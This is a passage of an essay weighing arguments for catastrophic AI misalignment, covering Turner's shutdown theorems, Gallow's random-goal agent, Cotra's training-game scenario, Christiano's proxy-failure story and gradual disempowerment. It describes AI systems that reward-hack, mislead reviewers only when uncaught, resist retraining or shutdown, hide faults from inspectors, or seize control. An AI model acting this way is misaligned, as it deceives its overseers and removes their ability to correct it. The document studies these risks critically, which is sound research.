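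Swamping is harder to rule out, because a small error can produce it. Suppose the tea-loving AI places an extra value of 0.001 units on every cup that people drink. If taking over would let it arrange a trillion extra cups, and it values the last cup as much as the first, it would gain a billion units. If the total extra value it places on tea can't exceed 1,000 units, no quantity of tea would be worth a takeover. Whether a slight misalignment is harmless therefore depends on whether that total has a limit and on how much the AI could get by taking over. Thorstad doesn't discuss this possibility, although his definition of swamping allows for it.

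#### Tomatoes, keys and tumours

Defenders of the argument can point to AIs that learned the wrong thing. Developers often reward a proxy for what they want, and an AI may find a way to score well on the proxy alone. One agent had to minimise the number of dry tomato plants it could see, so it put a bucket over its head. Another was supposed to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one but was rewarded for the height of the red brick, so it stood the red brick on end instead of stacking it.

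An AI can also learn the wrong goal from a good reward if that goal and the intended one coincide during training, which is called goal misgeneralisation. For example, an agent that learned to open chests with keys came to value the keys themselves, and in a place with plenty of keys it collected them and ignored the chests. Another agent that learned to harvest trees where they were common cut down whole forests elsewhere. Faults like these may be hard to notice in an advanced AI, because people can't easily interpret its internal workings and it may have a reason to lie about its goals.

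Thorstad accepts these cases as evidence that AIs will be misaligned to some degree. But he argues that most involve very simple systems, and that none comes close to the kind of misalignment that would lead an AI to try to disempower humanity. He says the same of a thought experiment by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, in which people ask a superintelligence to cure cancer as quickly as possible and it gives everyone tumours so that it can run more trials. The story depends on a machine that has learned nothing about what people want beyond the goal it was given, and Thorstad, like Barnett, thinks language models have learned much more than that. He also expects wider training to make bizarre errors rarer, as wider experience does for humans.

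To illustrate, he told OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly. The model listed sensible strategies. When he asked whether it would consider giving everyone tumours, it said no, because its goal would be to save lives and end suffering. It also rejected hoarding keys and leaving the chests shut.

This is weak evidence about what a powerful AI would do. As Yudkowsky points out, an AI can know what people value without wanting it. GPT-4o also had no ability to give anyone tumours and nothing to gain from doing so, and in the keys example it described a game without playing it. Thorstad himself remarks that a system that wanted to disempower humanity would hardly help itself by saying so. The conversation does count against a literal reading of Russell's story, since an AI with GPT-4o's knowledge wouldn't hand out tumours in the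 belief that nobody would mind. To learn what a powerful AI wants, researchers would have to observe its behaviour when it has real tools and something to gain.

Training an AI on a wider variety of tasks also has a limit, because developers can't safely give it a real chance to seize control of the world. Its first such chance would be a new situation, however much it had learned.

### Counting the goals that favour staying on

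Many sceptics remain unconvinced by informal arguments like this one, so some researchers have tried to prove mathematically that most agents would seek power. The best-known result is in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019), which appeared at a conference in 2021.

They study agents in simplified worlds called Markov decision processes. Each world is always in one of a fixed number of states, and the agent's action and sometimes chance determine which state comes next. A reward function gives each state a number. A policy specifies the agent's action in every state, and it is optimal if no other policy would earn more reward.

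In a simple example, an agent can either let someone switch it off or stay on. If it is switched off, the world enters a state called Off and stays there for ever. If it stays on, it can steer the world into state A, B or C and keep it there. The agent's only goal is a high average reward over the very long run, so only the final state matters.

There are 24 ways to rank four states (Off, A, B and C) from best to worst without ties. Off comes first in six of them, and an agent with one of those rankings should let itself be switched off. In the other 18, or three quarters of the total, A, B or C comes first, so the agent should stay on, even though none of these rankings includes a wish to survive.

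The general proof works by swapping rewards. Suppose an agent gets 10 for Off, 4 for A, 3 for B and 1 for C, so it prefers to be off. Swapping the rewards for Off and A produces an agent that gets 10 for A and prefers to stay on. Every reward function that favours shutdown has a partner of this kind, so the functions that favour shutdown can't be in the majority. Shuffling one set of rewards in every possible way produces a group of reward functions that Turner and colleagues call an orbit. They prove that, under certain conditions, at least half of the functions in every orbit favour avoiding shutdown.

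The figure rises to three quarters in the example because Off can swap its reward with A, B or C, and each swap gives a different reward function that favours staying on. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Prasad Tadepalli proved the stronger result for a toy world with four such final states. They add that in the video game Pac-Man, perhaps only one reward function in a million would make dying immediately the player's best option.

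#### A definition of power

Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve many different goals. They measure how much power a state *s* gives an agent as follows:

POWER(*s*) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[*V*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

*V*(*s*) is the total reward that an agent starting in *s* can expect if it acts optimally. The definition subtracts *R*(*s*), the reward for *s* itself, because the agent is already there and can't affect that reward. E is an average over possible reward functions. The discount rate γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count compared with present ones, and the fraction at the front stops the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

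If every state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in one state forever has a power of 1/2, the average of one such number. An agent that can choose which of two states to stay in has a power of 2/3, because it can take the better one. Having more options gives an agent more power, even before anyone knows which option it will prefer.

This definition of power doesn't imply that an optimal agent seeks it. Turner and colleagues describe a small world in which one move gives an agent more power than another but is the better move for only a third of randomly chosen reward functions.

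### What follows from the count

The shutdown theorem applies only if the world has a finite number of states, the agent knows which state it is in, and its policy is optimal. Shutdown must be permanent, and the agent must have at least one other state in which it could stay. The agent must also care about the long run, because an agent that cares only about its next reward doesn't benefit from options many steps away. Turner and colleagues have a second theorem that applies to agents with any degree of patience, but it requires one choice to lead to an exact copy of the options that the other choice offers, plus some more. They admit that this condition is hard to satisfy.

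They also say they haven't proved that a superintelligent AI would seek power. Real agents usually see only part of their surroundings, and the policies they learn are rarely optimal.

#### A majority of goals isn't a high probability

The larger problem is that the theorem counts reward functions regardless of how likely an AI is to have them. If developers assigned rewards at random, three quarters of the agents in the example would choose to stay on. But developers try to choose rewards that lead to good behaviour. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this, though they think it may still be hard to find rewards that don't encourage harmful power-seeking.

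Thorstad illustrates the point with an old lady who wants to cross the street. He values helping her at 1 and robbing her at −100. Shuffling these values can give someone who thinks robbing her is mildly good and helping her is terrible, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have turned out that way. If he adds blackmail and murder to the list of things he might do to her, three quarters of the shuffled versions of him prefer some crime to helping, but lengthening the list doesn't make him any more likely to be a criminal.

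His example is a good reply to anyone who treats the three quarters as a probability. It is less reassuring about AI, because it assumes that training shapes an AI's values about as reliably as a decent upbringing shapes a person's. Yudkowsky thinks training is much less reliable, and the theorem can't settle the disagreement because it doesn't include training.

A later result applies more closely to real AIs. Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, describes 2023 work by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar, who consider only goals that would have led to good performance in training. This restriction excludes many of the reward functions that no sensible training would produce. They argue that an agent with one of the remaining goals would probably still avoid shutdown in a new situation. But their argument is theoretical, and Clark notes that it assumes the agent acquires one of these goals.

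#### Dreamland

Thorstad also shows that the count is easy to reverse. He replaces the Off state with Dreamland, a large network of states that an agent can move around in but never leave. Agents there can only do harmless things, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has 97 states and there are three states outside it, then 97% of strict rankings put a Dreamland state first. The reasoning that implied most agents would avoid shutdown now implies that most would enter Dreamland and stay there.

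If real AIs would behave like this, developers have an easy way to make them safe. If they wouldn't, that is presumably because a sensible agent would see that counting 50 sheep is much the same as counting 51. But then the number of states isn't a good guide to what agents will do, and there is no reason to trust it in the original case either.

Counting only the differences that people care about, the real world probably contains far more variety outside any Dreamland than inside it. But using this point to defend the theorem requires an assumption about which differences matter to an AI, and the theorem was attractive because it seemed to need no such assumption.

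#### Staying on and taking over

An agent that avoids shutdown hasn't necessarily disempowered anybody. The example with states A, B and C doesn't contain any people. Thorstad points out that an AI might keep its options open so that it can help humanity or save the whales. He thinks resistance to shutdown matters mostly at a later stage of the argument for catastrophe, where it explains why people couldn't switch off an AI that was already trying to take over, but not why the AI would try.

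Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal agents that care about the distant future will tend to gather resources at the expense of everyone else. But they present this as an extrapolation from their results, and say they don't yet understand formally when or why agents that seek power would disempower others.

#### Simple and complex goals

The theorem also doesn't support the idea that AI is dangerous because values are complex. It applies to each orbit separately, however simple or complicated the rewards are. If an agent gets 1 for Off and 0 for everything else, shuffling its rewards produces four different reward functions, and three of them give the highest reward for staying on. If an agent instead has four unrelated rewards that each take a million digits to write down, shuffling them produces 24 reward functions, and 18 of them, again three quarters, give the highest reward for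 staying on.

### An agent with random desires

Another way to test instrumental convergence is to suppose that an AI's goals might be random and work out what it would then do. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* (2024) describes a superintelligent agent called Sia, which is perfectly rational and always does whatever has the highest expected utility. We have no reason to expect Sia to prefer one possible course of history to another, and knowing how much it likes one doesn't help us predict how much it likes the others.

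Sia is equally likely to prefer either of any two actions, even if the two are taking over the world and leaving it alone. When there are three or more actions, some can be more likely than others to be Sia's favourite, and Gallow finds three such biases.

Sia is more likely to choose actions that leave less to chance. Suppose it can choose outcome 1 for certain, outcome 2 for certain, or a coin toss between outcomes 3 and 4. If how much it values each outcome is a random draw from the same bell curve, it chooses the coin toss about 30% of the time and each of the certain outcomes about 35% of the time. It chooses the coin toss less often because the toss's value is an average of two outcomes' values, and averages are less often extreme. Gallow measures how little an action leaves to chance by squaring the probability of each outcome, adding the squares and taking the square root of the sum.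 The result is 1 for a certain outcome and about 0.71 for a fair coin toss.

A second bias is towards actions that allow more choices later. Gallow describes a game in which Sia is offered a different prize every day and has to take it or wait for the next one. If there are five prizes, Sia has only a one in five chance of liking the first one best, so it will probably wait.

Sia also tends to keep its desires as they are. Suppose it can choose either *a* or *b* if it keeps its present desires, but will certainly choose *a* if it changes them. Two of its three possible futures then involve keeping its desires. If each of the three is equally likely to be the one Sia likes best now, it will keep its desires two times out of three.

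These biases are less alarming than they sound. For example, an agent that likes to have choices later isn't always careful to stay alive. Gallow imagines offering Sia a choice between safety, which ends the game, and a round of Russian roulette, which leads to the same choice again if Sia survives. Sia will probably play, because roulette can lead to many further choices. Killing all humans might also reduce the number of choices Sia makes, since other agents tend to force decisions on it. Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, resources, better technology or greater intelligence, which are most of the items on Bostrom's list.

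He also warns against confusing "more likely" with "likely". Someone asked to pick a number between one and a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, because people like round numbers, but they probably won't say either. Similarly, Sia might be more likely to exterminate humanity than to take up gardening, but still very unlikely to do either.

#### How much the histories matter

Gallow gets weaker results than Turner and colleagues partly because he lets Sia care about everything that happens, including its own actions. For example, Sia might want to calculate digits of pi and strongly prefer not to interrupt its calculations to conquer anyone. In the shutdown example, by contrast, state C is worth the same however the agent got there. Gallow thinks his approach is more realistic because agents in the real world can care about how they reach an outcome.

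But random desires about whole histories are a strange model of a goal. An agent that wants paperclips likes nearly all the histories that contain a lot of them, which is why steel and factories are useful to it. How much Sia likes one history is unrelated to how much it likes another that differs by a single paperclip, so it is unsurprising that resources are of little use to Sia. The AIs that people build will presumably have more structured desires, though that structure could just as well include an aversion to harming people.

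Clark defends the older view without treating desires as random or assuming a probability distribution over goals. If a goal takes time to achieve, an agent that is shut down too early will achieve less of it, whatever the goal is. But he concedes that this establishes only an incentive to avoid shutdown, not that an AI will act on it. An employee loses money by retiring early, but many do so because they would prefer to do other things.

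### Whether a rational agent would keep its goals

Gallow finds the bias towards keeping one's desires the most plausible part of Bostrom's list. It is also the part that matters most for corrigibility. But Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to protect its goals.

They object that an agent is irrational in this sense only if it fails to take the means to a goal it still has. An agent that gives up a goal no longer has it, so it isn't failing in this way. A man who stops practising the violin is irrational if he still wants to play well, but not if he has lost interest, even though he will now never play well.

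If this is correct, an AI could let people change its goals without being irrational. Häggström's paperclip maximiser, which nearly always decides to keep wanting paperclips, would be following a preference that rationality doesn't require.

The argument is more convincing for a goal that fades than for one that somebody is about to remove. Suppose an AI that wants paperclips learns on Monday that its developers will retrain it on Friday. It can predict that retraining will lead to fewer paperclips, so stopping the retraining is a means to a goal it still has. The violinist might likewise refuse a pill that would remove his interest in music if he wanted to play in next year's concert. Southan and colleagues may be right that an agent makes no error when its goal changes, but people who worry about AI mainly fear what it might do beforehand.

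### Where power is easier to predict

Tarsney finds more truth in instrumental convergence than Gallow does. He measures power by the range of results an agent can bring about, including gambles between results. An agent with random goals is more likely to choose one situation over another if the first allows it to do everything the second does and more. If the extra possibilities extend in every direction, as they might for an agent with more money or computing power, the agent is almost certain to choose the first situation and will accept at least a small risk to reach it.

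Survival usually passes this test. An agent that is still running can choose to do nothing, which has roughly the same effect on the world as being destroyed, and it also has other options. Tarsney admits that this comparison involves some idealisation. The argument wouldn't persuade Sia, which might care about the difference between doing nothing and not existing.

Most real choices give an agent some options and remove others, so they are much harder to rank. Tarsney compares two kinds of power over a lottery with four possible outcomes. One lets an agent rule out one outcome, leaving an equal chance of each of the other three. The other lets it raise the chance of one outcome to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each. The table gives the expected utility of each power for two agents that make the best use of it.

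| Agent | Power to rule out one outcome | Power to make one outcome likelier |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please (three outcomes worth 1, one worth 0) | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please (one outcome worth 1, three worth 0) | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The agent that is easy to please wants to avoid the only bad outcome, while the one that is hard to please wants a better chance of the only good one. Without some information about their goals, we can't predict their choices by judging which position is more powerful. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict the choices of agents whose goals are unknown.

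This problem largely disappears for an agent that could get absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. It could both rule out the worst outcome and guarantee the best, so it wouldn't have to choose between those aims. No real agent will have absolute power, but coming very close to it would be almost as attractive. Tarsney therefore expects most agents that maximise expected utility to be tempted by near-absolute power, unless they already have very good prospects or would have to sacrifice a great deal to get it. If future AIs live in a world with many powerful rivals, where seeking power is risky and means giving up things like a quiet life, he thinks instrumental convergence may be of little use in predicting what they will do.

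Gaining power doesn't always mean taking it from someone else. Tarsney gives the example of friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that they would agree to any topping anyone suggested. Each of them has absolute power over the pizza without taking any from the others. People compete for power more when they want different things and won't give way. An AI with seriously wrong goals would be in that position if people were determined to stop it, but an AI that only wanted a bit more green tea in the world could probably get it by asking.

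### Whether rare is rare enough

Thorstad looks for a reason to think that a wide range of agents would try to disempower humanity. Carlsmith's argument requires only that some agents seek power over people, provided the problem then grows until everyone has lost control. If 100 AIs each had an independent 1% chance of wanting to take over, the chance that at least one did would be 63%. Tarsney says that a 50% chance that the first superintelligent AI would want to take over would be more than enough to worry about.

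If one AI in 100 tried to seize power, it could still fail, because the other 99 could help people stop it. But the chances of different AIs trying may not be independent. A company might run a million copies of one model, and all of them would share any rare fault in that model.

Selection might also make ambitious AIs more common than they would be among agents with random goals. Suppose a company trains ten versions of an AI to run a business and keeps the one that makes the most money. That version may well be the one that pushes hardest for resources and is least willing to be interrupted. The company could repeat this with every new generation without intending to produce an AI that wants power. But it would also have reasons to reject versions it caught breaking the law or locking out their managers. And wanting to win more customers is still far from wanting to seize power, which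 most successful business people never try to do.

Defenders can make better use of Tarsney's exception, because Bostrom and Yudkowsky expect a superintelligence to be able to get near-absolute power. The exception also weakens Thorstad's comparison with people who don't rob banks or try to conquer the world. No one has ever had a safe and nearly certain way to take control of everything, so the fact that few people try is weak evidence that few would try if they had such a way. Thorstad can still reply that many people would choose not to, because they wouldn't want to do that to others. Tarsney agrees that AIs might have values that reliably deter them from seeking power, and he isn't sure whether it will be hard to give them such values.

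## Whether concern about alignment needs either argument

Concern about alignment might still be justified if Thorstad is right that very few AIs would want to disempower humanity, or if people could live quite happily with an AI whose values were slightly off. Some people who worry about AI don't rely on the fragility of value, and others don't rely on takeover, but each group needs another premise to replace the one it drops.

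### A broad target and a poor aim

Many sets of values may be good enough, which would give developers a broad target. Carlsmith points out that the orthogonality thesis gives no reason to expect them to miss it. A gun can point at almost anything, but that doesn't mean people can't aim guns. He thinks people usually fill this gap in the argument with fragility, which would make the target so small that developers would miss it by default. But he adds that someone could think the target is broad and still worry, if developers are bad enough at aiming.

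The agent that hoarded keys is a small example of training producing the wrong goal. The intended goal, opening chests, is neither complex nor especially fragile. The agent still failed to learn it, because keys had been scarce in training and picking up every one had always been rewarded.

A broader target helps more with random errors than with consistent ones. An archer whose arrows scatter at random will hit a wider target more often. But if her bow always shoots two metres to the left, widening the target by a few centimetres won't help, and neither will practising without seeing where the arrows land.

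Ajeya Cotra argued in 2022 that ordinary training has a consistent error of this sort. She imagines a company that trains one model to do scientific work remotely. The model first learns to predict text and images. People then score its performance on a wide range of tasks, and training strengthens whatever earned high scores. Cotra assumes that the company is racing its rivals, that this method is enough to produce a very capable AI, and that safety work consists mainly of correcting the bad behaviour the company notices.

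A model that can do all this work will have learned a good deal about its reviewers, including what they can check. Suppose one of its experiments fails and, for illustration, that an honest report earns 2 points, a misleading report that reviewers believe earns 10, and one they see through earns nothing. Misleading reports then score higher on average if reviewers miss more than one in five. A model that could tell which ones they would miss would score higher still by misleading them only in those cases. Penalizing the misleading reports that reviewers catch may teach the model to be honest, or it may teach it to mislead only when it expects not to be caught.

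Cotra concludes that training pushes the model towards doing whatever scores best, which she calls playing the training game. While people are in control, this looks much like good behaviour. The danger comes later, when many copies of the model do most of the company's research faster than anyone can follow. The copies might then achieve their own goals better by taking control of the scoring or making sure that nobody could retrain them.

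None of this requires human values to be complex or fragile. "Report your results honestly" is a short instruction, and the model fails to adopt it because its reviewers sometimes reward the opposite. Cotra relies instead on a point Yudkowsky also makes, that human raters make mistakes a capable AI can learn to exploit. She still needs instrumental convergence for the last step, since the copies seize control only because control is useful to them.

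The least secure step is the inference from what training rewards to what goals the model has. Alex Turner, whose theorem about shutdown came up earlier, has argued that rewards shape an AI's habits without necessarily becoming its goal. A model might develop a habit of flattering its reviewers without having any goal about who controls the scores next year. Cotra allows for other goals and thinks many of them would also favour takeover, but Thorstad's question of how many would favour it strongly enough still applies. Cotra's claim also covers only what happens without specific countermeasures. A company that used other AIs to help its reviewers find mistakes would change the numbers in the example, perhaps by enough to make honesty the better policy.

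### What people can measure

A campaign that wants Bob to vote for Alice can try a thousand messages and keep the ones that work. It is much harder to help Bob decide whether he should vote for her, because there is no quick way to test whether Alice would help create the kind of society he wants. In *What failure looks like* (2019), Christiano argues that machine learning will make people far better at persuading Bob than at informing him. He argues that it will also help police reduce reported crime more than actual crime, and help companies raise people's reported satisfaction more than the quality of their lives.

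The first half of his essay describes a disaster caused by this difference. Companies pursue profit, which at first is a fair proxy for serving customers, but eventually the easiest way to profit is to manipulate customers and capture regulators. Police forces keep complaints down by hiding their failures. Investors own shares in ever more profitable companies and try to use the money to change the world, but their advisers manipulate them into thinking they have succeeded.

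For a while people notice these problems and choose better proxies. As the economy gets more complicated, choosing proxies becomes too hard for people to do unaided, so they hand that job to machines as well. These machines also learn by trial and error, so somebody has to score them on something measurable too. Christiano expects that there may be no moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. People would be getting richer for some of this time, and a country that stopped using the machines would fall behind economically and militarily.

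Christiano's story does not require any AI to seize power. It replaces the AI's incentive to gain power with competition between organisations and the premise that much of what people want is hard to measure. This premise is different from the complexity of value, though the two are easy to confuse. Something simple can be hard to measure, as when a patient's pain is a single fact that no instrument may be able to read. Complex things can also be easy to check. A tax code runs to thousands of pages, but software can check most returns against it.

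The essay's second half does describe a takeover. Training may accidentally produce systems that seek influence, and these would make themselves useful until a crisis when they could disobey and get away with it. Christiano counts control of the military as influence, and he agreed with commenters that a report in Vox had missed this. He also conceded that the world of the first half might last only about a year before robots took over. He concentrates on that period because he thinks it is the last in which anyone could do much about the outcome.

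Carl Shulman, a commenter, doubted that this halfway state could last. He argued that people with fairly well aligned AIs would use them to build better ones and undo most of the manipulation, while people who had lost the ability to do that would go on to lose nearly all control over the future. Another commenter expected AI to improve human reasoning, which might let people keep up with choosing proxies. Christiano's own median expectation is that people will solve enough of the problem to avoid catastrophe.

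Another objection, from a critic of Christiano's essay, is that people try a new tool on everything, soon notice where it fails and stop using it there. The critic's example was George Dantzig, who invented a famous method for finding the best solution to problems with many constraints and once asked a computer to plan his diet. Its first menu included 500 gallons of vinegar. He removed vinegar from the list of foods, and the next menu included 200 bouillon cubes a day. After several more attempts, he stopped using the computer's menus and went back to eating sensibly.

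Dantzig could read the menu before he ate anything. An automated company acts without waiting for approval of each step, and its mistakes may be harder to spot than the vinegar on Dantzig's menu. Defenders of Christiano added that his story is about a world in which AI runs most of the economy, so earlier tools are a poor guide to it. When the critic asked for early signs, they suggested social media feeds that maximise clicks by making users' tastes more extreme and so more predictable. How far the feeds had this effect is disputed. If they did, the case supports Christiano's claim about proxies. But people also noticed and complained, and the critic's view depends on people doing so.

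### Institutions that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes another way people could lose control, without a takeover. It distinguishes explicit means of control, such as voting and choosing what to buy, from the implicit influence people have because institutions depend on them. A government that needs taxpayers and soldiers can't ignore its population forever, and a company that needs workers has to keep them reasonably willing to work. If AI does the work instead, institutions lose this reason to serve people.

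Losses of human influence in one area worsen losses in others. Suppose a company replaces its staff with AI. The former staff have less to spend and can no longer threaten to strike. The government collects more of its revenue from AI companies, so it gives more weight to what they want. Voters may try to reverse this, but AI also produces much of what they read and watch. Kulveit and colleagues think the result could be an effectively irreversible loss of human influence, which they count as an existential catastrophe. 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, stresses in *Gradual disempowerment* that this could happen even if developers stopped AIs from seeking power.

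This argument assumes that institutions serve people largely because they need people. One online commenter listed two reasons to treat someone well even if you don't care about them: they work better and make less trouble. An economy run by AI could remove both reasons. He thought the reply that parents would still want human teachers missed the point, because somebody also has to want to pay for schools, and a government has less reason to educate people whose work it doesn't need.

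States that live off oil are the usual comparison. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) names Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, and claims that most citizens of such states live in abject poverty. That isn't true of Saudi Arabia or Oman. Both governments have shared a good deal of their oil money with citizens but given them little say in government, so the comparison better supports the narrower claim that people can lack influence without being poor. Norway is an encouraging but partial counterexample. It was a well-established democracy before it found oil, and its citizens kept control of the government afterwards, but it still needed them to work.

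The process could begin while people are still employed. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, predicts that workers will compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with AIs acting alone. If those teams are more efficient but their work serves human values less well, important work could gradually stop reflecting what people want.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes matters worse and leave out the organised opposition that a real society would produce. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's comparison of a technology to an open door, which people can decide not to walk through. He even expects that fear of advanced AI could cause a sudden social upheaval before the technology arrives.

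This is a fair criticism of any forecast in which trends continue unchanged. It has less force against Christiano, who expects popular reform movements and expects some governments to try to stop, and explains why he thinks these efforts would fail. Jedlička gives good reasons to expect resistance, but he would need a further argument to show that it could overcome competition between companies and between states.

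A related objection is that well-aligned AIs would warn people about what was happening. They probably would, but a manager who gets an accurate warning may still replace her staff, because a company that keeps its workers can lose customers to one that doesn't. A legislature that still answers to voters could make better use of warnings, because it can impose the same rule on every company.

### Accidents without lasting goals

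Concern about alignment needs neither the fragility argument nor the takeover argument if the worry is that AI is unreliable. Carlsmith's six premises, from *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), are about AIs that plan in pursuit of objectives, but he notes that there are other versions of the worry. An AI can do serious damage without any objective that lasts beyond its current task. For example, a hospital might ask an AI to free some storage space, and the AI might delete the only copy of its patients' records. The AI would have no reason to hide what it did, and the records would be lost because it judged badly and had more authority than it needed.

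Much simpler software has caused harm this way. In August 2012, a faulty program at the trading firm Knight Capital lost about $440 million in about 45 minutes. The firm nearly collapsed, but its staff switched the program off and the stock market kept operating.

Accidents like these would be a catastrophe for humanity only if the failures were too large or too numerous to recover from. Christiano describes how this might happen. In his scenario, a war or a serious cyberattack puts some automated systems in conditions that were absent from their training, and they fail. Their failures create unfamiliar conditions for other systems, and by then people can no longer run essential services by hand. However, he thinks this catastrophe would differ from an ordinary accident mainly because powerful, influence-seeking systems would remain afterwards and people couldn't get rid of them. If the systems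 had no goals, survivors might face terrible losses, but they could rebuild without the systems working against them.

### Whether people could repair the errors

That difference is the basis of a strong argument for keeping instrumental convergence. A dangerous fault in a new car usually causes some accidents, which lead to a recall and a better design. Engineers have made most technologies safer this way. If an AI never resisted correction, its makers could treat wrong values as one more fault to find and fix. Complex values might make the work slow and expensive, but people could keep trying.

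On one view, misalignment differs from ordinary faults, such as cracks in a bridge, because an AI that wants to keep its goals may work against the people repairing it. It might hide its faults from inspectors, as in Bostrom's treacherous turn, or copy itself before a recall.

Cotra's case depends on the model resisting retraining. If her model played the training game but never resisted, the company would have a dishonest product, which it could withdraw once it found out. The complexity of human values and the imprecision of training are reasons to expect faults, and resistance might make those faults permanent. The main exception is a single mistake that can't be undone, such as one by an AI with authority to launch nuclear weapons.

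Gradual loss of control is the best candidate for a counterexample. To repair a fault, somebody has to notice it, want to fix it and have the power to do so. In Christiano's story, people may not notice because the measurements look fine. In Kulveit and colleagues' account, people may notice but lack the power, while those who have it profit from leaving things alone. None of these obstacles requires an AI that resists correction. Similarly, closing a coal-fired power station can take decades because its owners, workers and customers care a great deal about whether it stays open.

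It is less clear that such obstacles would last forever. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines survivors as permanently disempowered if they have lost meaningful influence and will never have a realistic way to regain it. Dependence alone may not meet the second condition. People who rely completely on obedient machines can still order them to do something else, though the change might be very disruptive.

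In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano gave two reasons why people eventually couldn't reverse a handover. They would have no alternative to the system they had built, and the system could stop them from changing it. Lacking an alternative makes a reversal difficult rather than impossible, so the claim that people couldn't reverse it depends on someone or something stopping them. That could be a small group of owners whose machines obey them, which would be a human dictatorship, or the machines themselves, in which case the argument again depends on AIs that resist correction.

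A third possibility is that nobody in particular does it. Companies and governments that gather money and influence tend to grow at the expense of those that don't, whether or not anyone plans it. Christiano makes a similar point about organisms and corrupt bureaucrats. Competition can therefore produce organisations that protect their own position, much as instrumental convergence predicts for a single agent, even if every AI inside them is docile. Gradual disempowerment can happen without a power-seeking AI, but it is hard to see how it could become permanent if nothing sought power.

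### What each case recommends

Someone who mainly fears that training will fail to give an AI the intended goals should want better feedback in training, and tests in conditions unlike those the AI trained in. It would also make sense to work on corrigibility and to restrict what a new AI can do until people have seen how it behaves. A more complete description of human values would help very little.

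If misleading proxies are the problem, people need a way to check results without using the same proxies. A survey of crime victims, for example, can reveal crimes that never reached the police, as long as the police don't run the survey. In the recorded talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano also suggests that people are more likely to understand AI systems if there are fewer of them and more human work goes into each deployment. Competing companies have little reason to accept the extra expense individually, so this would probably require regulation.

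Gradual disempowerment calls for laws that keep institutions dependent on people, or that give people a secure share of what AI produces. *Token Taxes* proposes taxing the use of AI by the token, the small unit of text that a language model reads and writes, and argues that governments should pass such a tax before they lose the incentive. A tax passed too late could make the problem worse, because a government that lived off AI revenue, much like one that lives off oil, would depend less on its citizens. The tax protects citizens only if they also control how the government spends the money.

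The remedies for unreliable AI are mostly familiar: backups, narrow permissions, gradual release, legal liability, and staff who can still do the work if the system fails. They also help against a power-seeking AI, although a capable enough one might get around them.

Some of the policies conflict. Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs property and contract rights, which could make takeover less likely. But those rights would also let AIs lawfully accumulate wealth and compete with people for influence, which is much of what worries Kulveit and colleagues.

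## How much is lost when an AI's values are slightly wrong

Whether people could safely let AIs gain wealth and influence depends partly on what the AIs would do with the world if they ended up with most of it. The last step in the argument from complex values to catastrophe is fragility, the claim that even slightly wrong values would produce a future worth very little to humans. A small invented case makes it possible to work out how much value a particular error would lose, which Yudkowsky's examples, such as the mind that lacks boredom, do not.

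### An illustration with three goods

Suppose someone wants friendship, art and knowledge, and an AI has 9 units of resources to divide among them. The table shows the value of four divisions under two views of how the goods combine. If value is the product of the three amounts, having none of one good makes the others worthless. If value is the sum of the amounts' square roots, more of one good can partly make up for less of another.

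| Friendship, art, knowledge | Value as a product | Value as a sum of square roots |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 3, 3 | 27 (the best possible) | 5.20 (the best possible) |
| 4, 4, 1 | 16 (59%) | 5.00 (96%) |
| 4.5, 4.5, 0 | 0 | 4.24 (82%) |
| 9, 0, 0 | 0 | 3.00 (58%) |

An AI that values all three goods but gives too little weight to knowledge might choose 4 of each of the other two and 1 of knowledge. An AI whose goal leaves knowledge out chooses 4.5, 4.5 and 0, which is worth nothing if the goods can't substitute for one another and 82% of the best result if they can. The loss also depends on whether the AI has omitted a good or only misjudged its weight.

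More complex values can make a single omission less harmful. With 100 goods instead of three, omitting one loses only about 0.5% of the value if value is a sum of square roots. If value is a product, omitting one still destroys all of it.

The AI in the last row makes a different mistake. It thinks the goods are interchangeable and that friendship is 1% better than the other two, so it spends everything on friendship. The 1% error does this much damage only because the AI is also wrong about how the goods combine.

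### When an incomplete goal does unlimited damage

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out when leaving something out of an AI's goal is disastrous. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. Resources are limited, so eventually increasing one attribute means reducing another. The person has to act through a robot whose goal includes only some of the attributes, and the robot pursues that goal as far as it can.

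They give the example of a system that recommends content online. Its designer cares about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community, and adds up the four to get the total value. Because space and attention are limited, the squares of the four amounts can't add up to more than 100. The best result is 5 of each, for a total of 20.

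Suppose the designer tells the system to pursue only revenue and engagement. The system takes resources from diversity and well-being until both are at their minimum, because it can use those resources for its goal. If the minimum is zero, revenue and engagement end up at about 7.1 each, for a total of 14.1. That would be a loss for a site that started with a total of 17, but it is still 71% of the best possible total.

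The damage is much worse if a neglected attribute can keep falling. As a simpler example, suppose someone cares about savings (*x*) and rest (*y*), where 0 is an ordinary level of each, and can gain one only by giving up the same amount of the other. Their utility is −2<sup>−*x*</sup> − 2<sup>−*y*</sup>, so a shortage of either quickly becomes very unpleasant, while a surplus adds little. They start with savings of −2 and rest of 2, and ask a robot to maximise their savings. Their utility rises from −4.25 to −2 as both reach 0. As the robot keeps trading rest for savings, utility falls to about −8 when savings reach 3 and about −1,024 when they reach 10.

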